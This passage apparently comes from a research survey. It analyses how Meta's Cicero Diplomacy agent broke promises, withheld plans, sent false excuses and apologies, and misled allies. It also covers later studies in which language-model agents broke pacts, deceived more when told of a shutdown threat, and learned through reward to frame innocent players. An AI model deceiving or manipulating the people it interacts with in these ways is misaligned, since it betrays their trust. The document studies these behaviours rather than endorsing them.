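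The filter also checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so a false reason for a move or a false claim about a third player could pass. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an analysis published shortly after Cicero's release, describes a game in which Cicero truthfully announced that its fleet would enter the Black Sea, but said this was to support a move it was already supporting from elsewhere.

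The speed of Cicero's games against people could also make its statements false, even if the language model described Cicero's intent perfectly. Separate machines handled its conversations with each of the other players, and a new message from Germany did not interrupt a message that Cicero was already writing to England. England could therefore receive a plan that was slightly out of date.

### Why a promise did not bind

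On the podcast No Priors, Noam Brown, one of Cicero's creators, recalls a player who was nervous about Cicero's units near the border. Cicero replied that it was heading in the other direction and gave its word that it would not attack. According to Brown, this really was its plan. But the promise did not constrain Cicero's later moves.

Cicero chooses the orders $a_i$ that have the highest value of

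$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

The symbols mean the same as in Diplodocus's formula, except that $\tau_i$ now also takes account of the conversation.

Suppose Cicero has promised to withdraw, and the network now gives withdrawing a 90% chance and a surprise attack 1%. The second term is then higher for withdrawing by $0.003 \times \log 90$, or about 0.0135. Cicero will still attack if doing so raises its expected score by more than about 1.4 percentage points, which is a fairly modest gain given that an average player scores 14.3%.

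The second term favours what people would do after the conversation, and people sometimes break their word, so it doesn't quite favour keeping promises either. If players in some position usually promised peace and then attacked, the term would favour attacking.

The conversation does influence the choice in another way. Cicero considers only 35 sets of orders for each player, mostly those that the imitation network rates as likely given the conversation. It may therefore never consider a betrayal that would be very surprising after what it has said. But this protection depends on the network rating the betrayal as unlikely, and the network's input might no longer include a promise made many turns ago. MetaAI_Official explains that memory limits restricted the models' input to a few turns of dialogue.

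Recomputing the plan after every message made Cicero a better partner in some ways, because it could accept a good suggestion or respond to a warning, as in the negotiation with England. But Cicero could also tell England one thing, change its plan after hearing from Germany and never send a correction. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab" but sometimes changes its mind. The other player can't easily tell an intentional backstab from a change of mind. Both break a commitment, and both are betrayals if Cicero attacks a partner. Some critics reject the developers' account altogether, and *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes a survey that accuses Cicero of "premeditated deception".

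Cicero also had no way to calculate how breaking a promise would hurt it later. Its value network was trained on games without messages, and its only inputs were the board and recent orders. It could learn that neighbours in certain positions tend to fight back, but it could not distinguish an attack that broke a promise to Austria from one made without any promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviators had a similar weakness and lost to neighbours that punished them. Cicero's imitation network might predict that an offended player will be less cooperative next turn, but only after the offence, too late to avoid it.

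### Leaving things out

If an agent always states its plans, its victims can prepare for its attacks. The researchers compare this to announcing that you will play Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so they added a filter that removes messages likely to lower Cicero's expected score.

The filter works on eight candidate messages at a time. For each one, Cicero predicts how the message would change the recipient's orders, then calculates how well its own planned orders would do against the changed ones. If the best and worst messages differ in value by more than a set threshold, the filter removes the three worst. Cicero then picks at random from those left. The researchers chose the threshold so that the filter would remove messages about 15% of the time.

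For example, suppose Cicero plans to attack Belgium and drafts two honest messages to France, which owns it. One mentions the attack, and the other discusses Italy without mentioning Belgium. The first would lead France to defend Belgium, so Cicero would probably filter it out. The second would pass that filter. It would also pass the check for contradictions, because a message about Italy doesn't change how likely the attack on Belgium is. MetaAI_Official states that Cicero may "strategically withhold details" from a player it intends to attack.

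Cicero could also stay silent toward a player it planned to attack. During the first two years of a game, a rule made it try to write to every player each turn. After that, a similar rule covered only the players it planned to cooperate with, by supporting each other's units or attacking the same opponent. A separate network could still trigger a message to an intended victim, but no rule required one.

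An agent can manipulate other players by choosing which true messages to send. The writer Gwern, in a passage quoted by *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that honesty is a property of a whole system and that a combination of honest parts can still deceive. An agent that selects messages by their expected value may prefer a truthful message that happens to lead a neighbour into a vulnerable position, and then attack when the opportunity arises.

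This is a real possibility, but Cicero's design limits it. Its self-play training did not include conversation, so its language model could not learn from reward which messages set up later betrayals. The value filter considers how a message affects the recipient's orders this turn, and it discards only the worst candidates. It could favour a message that makes France leave Belgium undefended this turn. Cicero could not plan a friendship over several turns in order to exploit it, although its value network might give higher ratings to positions in which a trusting neighbour had left itself open to attack.

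Telling the truth about current plans could also make Cicero exploitable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On the Diplomacy AI* that a player who knew how Cicero worked could ask about its plans every turn. For example, a question about Belgium just before the deadline would force Cicero to reveal its plan, avoid the question or not reply. An experienced player would probably find the last two suspicious. Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against a machine, so they had no reason to try this.

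### Why the designers ruled out lying

The developers had strategic reasons for wanting an honest agent. MetaAI_Official argues that the best human players lie very rarely, because lying destroys trust they need later. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reports that honesty is more common in high-level play, where lasting alliances allow more complex plans.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also quotes a more specific explanation from Adam Lerer, another of the developers. He said Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying", so it did not deceive effectively, and the team abandoned deception. An agent that underestimates how much lying will hurt it later will lie more often than is best for its own score. A rule against false statements avoids this problem without requiring the agent to estimate that harm.

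The same reasoning applies to breaking promises, which also reduces trust. But the team couldn't forbid Cicero to change its plans, because then a neighbour could obtain a promise and exploit it. They could instead have penalised broken promises more heavily, for example with a much larger $\lambda$ for orders that Cicero had discussed, but this would have required a way to recognise which statements were promises and when they expired. Kramár and colleagues' contracts avoid this problem, but a sentence such as "I'll look after you" specifies no orders and has no end date.

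### How well Cicero played

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. If nobody had won by the end of the in-game year 1908, the game ended and the players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 per game.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won a 21-participant tournament in the league. No player indicated in messages during the games that they thought they were playing against a machine.

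Talking seems to have helped Cicero coordinate. For positions from these games, the researchers compared the orders Cicero played with those it would have chosen before any conversation that turn. Cicero and its partners supported moves the other actually made 2.6 times per game, compared with 2.1 under the pre-conversation orders. In the same positions, the figure would have been 1.6 for Diplodocus, which ignores messages, and the human players averaged 3.5.

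Meta AI presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths, and Andrew Goff, the former world champion who worked on the project, wrote that Cicero got clearly better results when it was honest and worked with its allies over the long term. The league results can't confirm this, because the team did not enter a version that lied. Cicero also had a strong planner, a value network from self-play and the ability to keep writing to six people at once, and any of these could explain its success. The developers did not test a version without intents, or one without dialogue, against people. MetaAI_Official explains that such agents would have frustrated the other players and quickly been recognized as AI.

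They did test some altered versions in simulated games. Each result in the table comes from 280 games between one agent and six copies of another.

| Lone agent | Average score among six agents that imitate people | Average score among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without sending messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero without sending or reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
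| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Cicero's score did not fall when the team removed its intents and filters, which were its main honesty measures. This is the closest the team came to testing honesty, but it is a poor test. The altered version wrote whatever a person might have written in the same position, whether or not this matched its plans, rather than lying skillfully. The imitating agents were also easy to fool. People tend to exchange many friendly messages with their allies, so the agents had learned to treat a large number of messages as a sign of friendship, and the content of the messages had little effect on them. The researchers warn against judging dialogue by such games.

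USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that other researchers later limited Cicero's messages and also found little effect on its score. This makes it even harder to credit honesty for the league results.

A direct test would keep the planner the same and change only the plan that Cicero describes. One version would describe its real plan, as Cicero does. The other would describe whichever plan led the recipient to give the orders best for Cicero. Both would play many anonymous games against people. The league would not be an ideal setting, because players could not see each other's usernames during games and so could not build reputations.

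## Did Cicero betray its allies?

Cicero's developers say that it never deliberately betrayed an ally. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of its games and concluded the opposite. They call Cicero "an expert liar" that planned deceptions, broke deals and told outright lies.

The two sides disagree about whether Cicero's promises were already false when it made them, though they mostly agree about what it wrote. If the promises were false from the start, Cicero failed at the kind of honesty its designers had worked hardest on.

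### The developers' reply

The developers gave their explanation in December 2022, before the accusation appeared, so it doesn't address particular examples. MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff added that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. He said the team could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan.

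Goff's account is valuable because he had seen Cicero's internal workings, but he is not a neutral witness, since he is a co-author of the paper by Bakhtin and colleagues. His "only ever" is also hard to reconcile with the developers' test of their filter against false statements, which left contradictions in about 0.9% of messages. At that rate, nearly 50 of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the online league, or slightly more than one per game, would have contradicted its plan at the moment it sent them. This estimate is rough because the test was small.

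Meta did not contest the accusation when the news agency AFP asked about it, according to Philstar's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024). The company said Cicero was purely a research project and that it had no plans to use the work in its products. This reply is weak evidence for either side, because a company might have many reasons not to argue.

### England and the North Sea

Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game that Cicero, playing France, won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. According to a summary of the research by Park and O'Gara (2023), Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England regarded as its own, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to support it in the North Sea, and England accepted. Finally, Cicero told Germany to move in and added that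 "England thinks I'm supporting him".

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have simply changed its mind, because it planned the attack with Germany before it made its deal with England. The table lists the plan Cicero would have needed at each point for its messages to be honest.

| Cicero's message | Plan that would make it honest |
|---|---|
| Proposes an invasion of the North Sea to Germany | Let Germany attack, or attack itself |
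| Promises England support in the North Sea | Support England there |
| Tells Germany to go ahead | Leave England without support |

Cicero may still have changed its plan, but it would have had to do so twice within a few messages. This is less implausible for Cicero than for a person, because Cicero recomputes its plan after every message and nothing in its design favours keeping the previous one. If supporting England and abandoning England had nearly the same value, small changes in what Cicero expected from either neighbour could have been enough to switch the plan and then switch it back.

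Cicero may instead have planned against England throughout, and a false promise may have got past its filters. Its language model tended to write friendly messages when Cicero planned an attack, and the filter for contradictions missed some false ones. Cicero's other filter, which discards messages likely to lower its score, might even have favoured the false promise over an honest warning, which would have led England to defend itself. This explanation seems at least as likely as Cicero changing its plans twice. If it is right, Goff was wrong that Cicero always meant what it wrote, but Cicero need not have devised a fake alliance in advance.

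The last message to Germany looks like a confession. By that point, Cicero was apparently not going to support England, and it left England believing that it would. The message is weaker evidence that Cicero had been scheming from the start, because the language model had learned to imitate human players, who write sentences like this when they conspire. Cicero did not store a scheme between messages, but it did read its earlier conversation with Germany, and imitating how such conversations continue could keep a plot going.

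The orders that Cicero's planner gave the language model for the message to England would largely show whether Cicero lied. If they included support in the North Sea, the promise matched the plan when Cicero sent it. Park and colleagues base their argument only on the messages.

Their accusation also goes further than their definition of deception, which is systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth. They say explicitly that a system can do this without literally having beliefs or goals, but they also describe the promise to England as one that Cicero "never intended to keep". That is a claim about Cicero's plans, so it needs evidence about them.

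### Two broken agreements and a girlfriend

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park and colleagues themselves present this as a betrayal rather than a premeditated deception. The agreement came first, so the developers' explanation fits easily, and they would presumably say that Cicero changed its mind. Even so, England was no better off, because Cicero made plans with Germany instead of warning England that the agreement was over.

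While playing Austria, Cicero also attacked Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. If so, the attack was preemptive. However, the planner gives the language model a list of orders without reasons, so the model had to supply a reason that a person might give. The explanation is therefore poor evidence of why Cicero attacked. A researcher could check it against the orders that Cicero predicted for Russia on that turn.

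The last example is a false statement that a change of plan cannot explain. After Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem more human. It may have, but imitation is enough to explain the lie, since people make such excuses in online games. The filter for contradictions compared messages with Cicero's orders, so it could not catch a lie unrelated to them.

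Park and colleagues also write that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game against England. An experiment in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives some reason to doubt that its messages mattered that much. The researchers ran 180 games among seven Ciceros, three of which could send messages. These three wrote normally in a third of the games, sent only messages about game actions in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Neither the normal messages nor those about game actions did significantly better than the random ones. The better of the two added only about 0.2 supply centres, whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But the recipients were all Ciceros, and a human playing England may have been easier to mislead.

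### How often Cicero broke its word

Park and colleagues report "numerous" examples but not how often they occurred, and two of the four described here come from a single game. Some broken promises are normal in Diplomacy, so the useful comparison is between how often Cicero breaks its promises and how often human players do.

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, researchers organised 24 games in which two to four people played and Ciceros took the remaining places. In total, people filled 69 places and Ciceros filled 99. Unlike Cicero's opponents in the league, these people knew in advance that they would face a bot. Turns lasted ten minutes, and most games ended after 14 rounds of movement.

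Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but Ciceros held 59% of the places and would have won about 14 if everybody had played equally well.

To count broken commitments, a program translated each message into the orders the sender had promised, then compared these with the orders the sender gave at the end of the turn. The count doesn't measure intentions, so the disagreement about Cicero's intentions doesn't affect it.

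| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

People broke their word more often per message, but Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per player, and harmless chat lowers a player's rate. The first and third rows cover the same pairs of players, so their totals are directly comparable. Cicero broke 53 commitments to people and people broke 63 to Cicero, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

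The program also made many mistakes. The researchers checked it on 4,792 messages, of which experts considered 28 to be lies. It flagged 20 of these and 19 others, so about half its flags were right (a precision of 0.51) and it found about seven in ten lies (a recall of 0.71). If false alarms were equally common in everybody's messages, they would account for about 28 of Cicero's 53 broken commitments and 21 of the people's 63. That would leave 25 for Cicero and 42 for the people, so Cicero would again look more reliable. But false alarms may not be equally common. For example, the program sometimes read a specific order into a short reply such as "Sure". Under either assumption, there is no sign that Cicero broke this kind of commitment more often than people did.

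The betrayals that the program misses matter more to the dispute. It recognises only promises about particular moves, so it misses broken alliances. In one game, a human playing Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then deceived it. The program found nothing because neither player had named a particular order. In another game, Germany agreed to demilitarise its border with France and then moved into the Ruhr. The program missed this because it looked back only as far as the previous message. For the same reasons, it would probably have missed Cicero breaking its agreement with England on a demilitarised zone and its pact with Russia. The low rate in the table is therefore compatible with Park and colleagues' examples.

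Cicero's developers say it made promises in good faith and then broke them, and human players did this too. The researchers asked players to label every message they sent as true, false or neutral. One person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message as true and then moved into Burgundy.

### Why players thought Cicero lied more

Players also marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. In a survey after the games, 45% of respondents agreed that human players had communicated transparently, but only 17% said this of the AI players.

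These suspicions were mostly wrong. In a sample of 1,868 messages, the recipients marked 289 as lies, and experts agreed with five of these. The experts found another seven lies that the recipients had believed. The 14.4% therefore measures distrust and is a poor guide to how often Cicero lied.

This may be partly because players could usually tell which opponents were bots. The researchers measured this with a score that is 1 when a player identifies every bot and mistakes no humans for bots. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. A player who changes plans after every message may also seem dishonest, even when each message is true.

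People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or about 5.3%, compared with 45 of their messages to other people, or about 2.0%. The researchers instead divide both counts by all the messages people sent. This makes lying to Cicero look six times as common, but it doesn't account for people writing to Cicero more often. USC Viterbi reports that people lied more to Cicero once they had recognised it as an AI.

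The researchers' explanation is that people didn't expect Cicero to hold a grudge. That expectation was largely correct. Cicero maximises its own score. MetaAI_Official explains that when all its options are equally good, for instance because it is certain to lose, it plays as a person might, which can include retaliation. When Cicero still has something to win, it has no such reason to punish anyone. Kramár and colleagues' deviators did best against agents that never retaliated, and the people in these games seem to have noticed a similar opportunity.

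Cicero was not especially persuasive either, which counts against calling it an expert liar. Before each negotiation, people entered their planned moves so the researchers could see when a conversation changed those plans. People followed 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions that would have changed their plans, compared with 21.1% of other people's. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". It may have been more persuasive in the league, where nobody knew it was a machine.

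### Silence before the attack, an apology afterwards

In the account collected by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra, another co-author of the Cicero research, recalls that Cicero stopped writing to a player once it had decided to stab them or do something else they would dislike. It also sometimes failed to reply when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero. Counting broken promises or searching for false plans would not detect this habit.

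According to Zijlstra, Cicero would draft messages that were honest about its intentions, and its filter for strategic value would reject all these honest drafts. That filter never rejects every draft by itself, so the filter for contradictions probably rejected others, such as friendly messages that hid the attack. Cicero sent no message when the two filters together rejected every draft.

If Cicero was still working with the player on the next turn, it would often apologise with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and claim that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. The victim would often accept that there had been a misunderstanding and keep cooperating, with Cicero now in a much better position.

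A system built not to state false plans could still behave this way. Cicero stated no plan when it stayed silent, and its apology was about the previous turn, which the filter for contradictions does not check. But the apology was false whenever Cicero had received the message in time, because it had then considered the ally's request and chosen something else.

Zijlstra's account is arguably better evidence of deception, by Park and colleagues' own definition, than their North Sea example. He describes a pattern that created a false belief and left Cicero better off. He helped to build Cicero, so he had little reason to exaggerate its dishonesty. But he gives no figures, so it is unclear how common the pattern was.

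The apology probably came from imitation. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero apologised because people in its training data often do so after a period of silence. Cicero's self-play games contained no conversation, so it could not have learned there that silence followed by an apology is an effective tactic. The filter for strategic harm could still have made Cicero more likely to send such an apology, if Cicero predicted that the recipient would respond with friendlier orders.

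### Detecting an offer that is too good to be true

A program that compares promises with orders can find a broken promise only after it has harmed the victim. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to spot deceptive offers before anybody acts on them. Their method, which they call counterfactual reinforcement learning, uses Cicero's value function to calculate what would happen if the recipient accepted or ignored an offer and the sender kept or broke their promise.

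Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to give the orders $\hat{a}_i$ and promises to give $\hat{a}_j$ in return. Let $a_i$ be what $i$ would otherwise do, $a_j$ a different move that $j$ might secretly make, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ the two players' estimated future rewards. The method calculates three numbers:

$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat{a}_i, \hat{a}_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat{a}_j)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat{a}_i, \hat{a}_j) - u_i(\hat{a}_i, a_j)$$

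$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat{a}_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender is honest. Switch is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender breaks the promise. Edge is how much better the sender's betrayal works when the recipient has accepted.

For example, France might offer England support in the North Sea if England sends another fleet north. With invented numbers, their expected scores could be:

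| England | France | England's score | France's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Keeps its promise | 22% | 20% |
| Ignores the offer | Keeps its promise | 18% | 19% |
| Accepts | Attacks | 10% | 28% |
| Ignores the offer | Attacks | 15% | 21% |

England would gain 4 points by accepting France's proposal if France is honest (the bait), but would lose 12 if France is lying (the switch). France would gain 7 points from the lie (the edge).

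Wongkamjan and colleagues fed these three numbers and an encoding of the message's text into a small neural network. They trained it on games between people who had labelled their own lies, then tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies (a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.238). The researchers also asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the messages. It flagged 55% of the lies, but it also flagged almost half of all messages. Only 9.5% of its flags were right, hardly better than the 8% expected from picking messages at random.

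Of the 61 lies that the new method missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal about orders. Much like the earlier program, it would therefore be little use against a vague promise of friendship or a false apology. It flagged 1.4% of messages in a larger collection of games that included Cicero. Human reviewers compared the senders' promises with their orders and confirmed 73% of these flags.

The method's only false alarm in the first test came when Germany made Russia an offer and kept its word, even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. The three numbers measure how tempting a betrayal would be, so they can flag a player who resists the temptation. They also leave out the trust the sender would lose by betraying the other player, because Cicero's value function doesn't account for conversations.

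The same calculation could help settle the dispute about Cicero. Researchers could apply it to the offers Cicero made in its league games and check whether its promises proved false more often when the edge was large. If so, the false promises would look less like accidents. The edge is close to what Cicero's filter for strategic harm already estimated.

### How honest was Cicero?

Judging by the developers' tests, Cicero was mostly truthful about its current plans, although its promise to England may have been an exception. This truthfulness did not extend to the reasons it gave for attacking, its excuses or its claims about a private life.

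Cicero kept promises about specific moves in the current turn roughly as well as people did, and possibly better. Nobody has counted how often it broke alliances or promises that covered several turns, and its design gives little reason to expect that it kept them when breaking them would have noticeably raised its score. It attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, which was a betrayal by the definition used here, whether or not Cicero intended to keep the agreement when it made it.

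Cicero misled players by omission, and its designers did not intend it to avoid this. Goff told Vice that Cicero usually answered direct questions about its plans honestly but did not volunteer information. He also said that it performed better even when it openly told players that it was attacking them, because a victim can't be sure whether to believe the announcement. If so, hiding its attacks may have gained Cicero less than its designers expected.

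Cicero's betrayals are evidence that an agent will abandon an ally when its planner, which learned its values from self-play, rates an attack highly enough. Its friendly promises and false apologies most likely came from imitating people, and its silences came largely from filters its designers added, so the betrayals are not evidence that it learned to lie from reward.

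## Do language models betray allies in strategy games, and does training them to win make it worse?

Cicero's language model learned only by imitating people, and a separate planner chose its orders. Many newer agents are single language models that both negotiate and choose moves. They break a large share of their promises in Diplomacy, but nobody had trained them to win it. When researchers rewarded language models for winning or for the models' own scores, the models became greedier or less honest in some games and changed how they deceived in others. No published study appears to have trained a language model on the outcome of Diplomacy with negotiation and counted its betrayals before and after training.

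### Broken promises in Diplomacy

The best evidence on models that haven't been trained to win comes from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026. The researchers wrote software that describes the board in text so that an ordinary language model can play the full game. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model from Mistral. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before moving, and games ended in the in-game year 1925 if nobody had won.

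The researchers counted broken promises in eight games from each of four models released in 2025. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. A second copy compared each promise with the orders France gave next and counted direct violations, indirect ones (such as supporting somebody else's attack) and failures to do what France had promised.

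| Model | Defence, such as non-aggression pacts | Neutrality | Joint attacks | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Both broke promises to join an attack at about the same rate. Most of the gap comes from promises of peace, which Kimi-K2 broke more than twice as often as Gemini did.

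The researchers suggest that the models understand the strategic disadvantages of keeping promises, because they tend to keep the ones that limit them least. A simpler explanation is that the models very often did nothing, which keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise of support. Mistral-Small told its units to hold in 58.9% of its orders under the standard instructions. The models also rarely used support orders and often got them wrong, so some of the broken support promises were probably mistakes. The behavior in the first column is the closest to betrayal.

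The researchers also tested the counting method only lightly. On 50 messages, GPT-4o gave the same judgment 84% of the time when they varied how random its answers were. This test measures consistency, so it doesn't show whether the judgments were correct.

GPT-4o's rate of broken promises can't be compared directly with how often people lie, so it doesn't show that language models are more treacherous. In twelve games between people that Wongkamjan and colleagues analysed, players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages, or 4.9%, as lies. That is a share of all messages, including idle chat, and it covers only statements the sender knew to be false. GPT-4o's figure is a share of promises, and it includes changes of mind and botched orders. Running the same two judges on human games would give a fair comparison.

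Breaking more promises did not clearly raise a player's score, which adds up the year the player survived to, its supply centres and a bonus for winning early. Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5, each with a margin of error of about three points. OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than Kimi-K2, and other players stayed friendly towards o3 even as it grew. When players could not negotiate, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 rose from 0.65 to 3.1 points. The researchers guess that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies, though they did not count its broken promises.

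Some of the betrayals were real. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded in 1906 that Italy pull back two armies or face war. Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 invaded anyway in spring 1908. In the private diary that each model kept, Kimi-K2 described the move from Tuscany to Rome as preparation for further expansion, so the attack was deliberate. It is unclear from the entry whether Kimi-K2 already meant to attack when it made the demand.

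In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, but Russia then moved on Ankara too, and Turkey was eliminated by autumn 1905. The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. That may be right, but the evidence is two selected games, and Kimi-K2 played a different power from a different position in each.

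Language-model agents can lie often but rarely betray. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents announce what they will do next turn. Without permission to lie, they made false announcements 44% of the time, which rose to 65% with permission. Most of the false announcements were bluffs, meaning threats to attack that the agent did not carry out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the target it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

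### Why these games are weak evidence about reward

An agent's instructions can account for much of its aggression. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the standard instructions gave each model the goal of "world domination" and advised it to "Expand aggressively" and avoid holding units in place. After each negotiation, the model also had to write down which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to carry them out, which presented breaking an agreement as a normal option.

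The researchers tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. In the most aggressive version, they told the model that holding never wins and compared its units to conquistadors. Hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1% of Mistral-Small's total, and Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten instead of three. The models were unchanged, so reward cannot have caused this rise in aggression.

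The wording of the instructions has a similarly large effect on deception. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested three models in a game against a person. None deceived under neutral instructions, and defining what counted as losing raised the rate to 1.28% at most. When the instructions included a threat of shutdown, Qwen-3-235B deceived in 42% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o still never did.

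Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about Diplomacy, including strategy advice and accounts of famous betrayals. Kimi-K2 may have invaded Italy because it was imitating the players in those accounts. Its developers had also trained it with reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could have made it either more or less ruthless. Testing this would require running the same games with a version of the model from before that training.

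In *Evolving Deception* (2026), rival agents bidding for work deceived by default, but their lies were not well matched to what wins. Telling GPT-5 that it was allowed to deceive increased the density of its deception from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its win rate. One would expect a reasonably close match if a model had learned to deceive because deception wins.

The same limits apply to separate research on language models in simulated nuclear crises, where the models had not been trained to win the simulation.

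### Training on Diplomacy without negotiation

*DipLLM* comes closest to a language model trained to win Diplomacy, though it plays the version without communication and learned about winning only indirectly. DipNet first played several hundred games. A search program then calculated good orders for each position, using the same kind of formula that keeps Diplodocus close to human play. The language model learned to reproduce these orders, with more weight on the more valuable ones.

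Against six copies of DipNet, this training raised the model's win rate from 6.7% to 25.2%. The researchers recorded wins, survivals and defeats, which do not show how the agent treated its neighbours. They describe one deception, in which DipLLM, playing England, used two armies to keep France busy while its fleets took the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic. England and France were already in a standoff, so this was not a betrayal.

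Training on human messages is another option. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that it makes a model's negotiating style more human. They measured tactics such as apologies, compliments and reassurance, which a model can use whether or not it keeps its promises.

### Training on games with hidden roles

Researchers have also studied games such as Werewolf, in which two players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves know each other's identity and kill a villager every night. Each day, everyone talks and then votes to execute one player. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers.

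He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three games of this kind. They first trained it to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the model's side won and a penalty for answers the game could not parse. The model played each starting position eight times against Google's Gemma 3 27B. Training made its choices from the better games more likely and those from the worse games less likely. It also penalized the model for diverging from the version trained only by imitation.

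Another language model then labelled the speeches without being told which version it was reading. It had every player's private information, so it could distinguish a mistaken accusation from a dishonest one. The table covers the hidden side (such as the werewolves) in the three training games and three new ones.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates from reward | After 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
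| Speeches accusing a player known to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Speeches stating a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Wins against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Wins against Qwen3.8-27B, never met in training | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

Reward made the model frame innocent players more often and state plain falsehoods less often. He et al. attribute this to other players being able to check a false claim against the record of the game but not to refute a suspicion. The drop in falsehoods excludes the game Undercover, in which hidden players have a different secret word from the others. After 180 updates, half of the hidden players' speeches in that game copied the other side's description, so it is unclear whether the model told fewer falsehoods overall.

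The rules require some deception, since a werewolf who admits its role will lose. The experiment can show which kinds of deception the reward favours, but not whether a model would deceive if it could also win honestly. Framing the victims is also not betrayal, because they were never the werewolves' allies.

The new tricks also seem to have been fitted to one opponent. The hidden side's win rate rose by more than 22 percentage points against Gemma but did not rise against Qwen3.8-27B. Cooperation among the majority carried over much better, and their win rate against the unfamiliar opponent rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. In Werewolf, the villager with the power to inspect others announced its findings more often, and villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. Some of this teamwork was crude. In one game, three villagers repeated the inspector's speech almost word for word, though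 they did vote out a werewolf.

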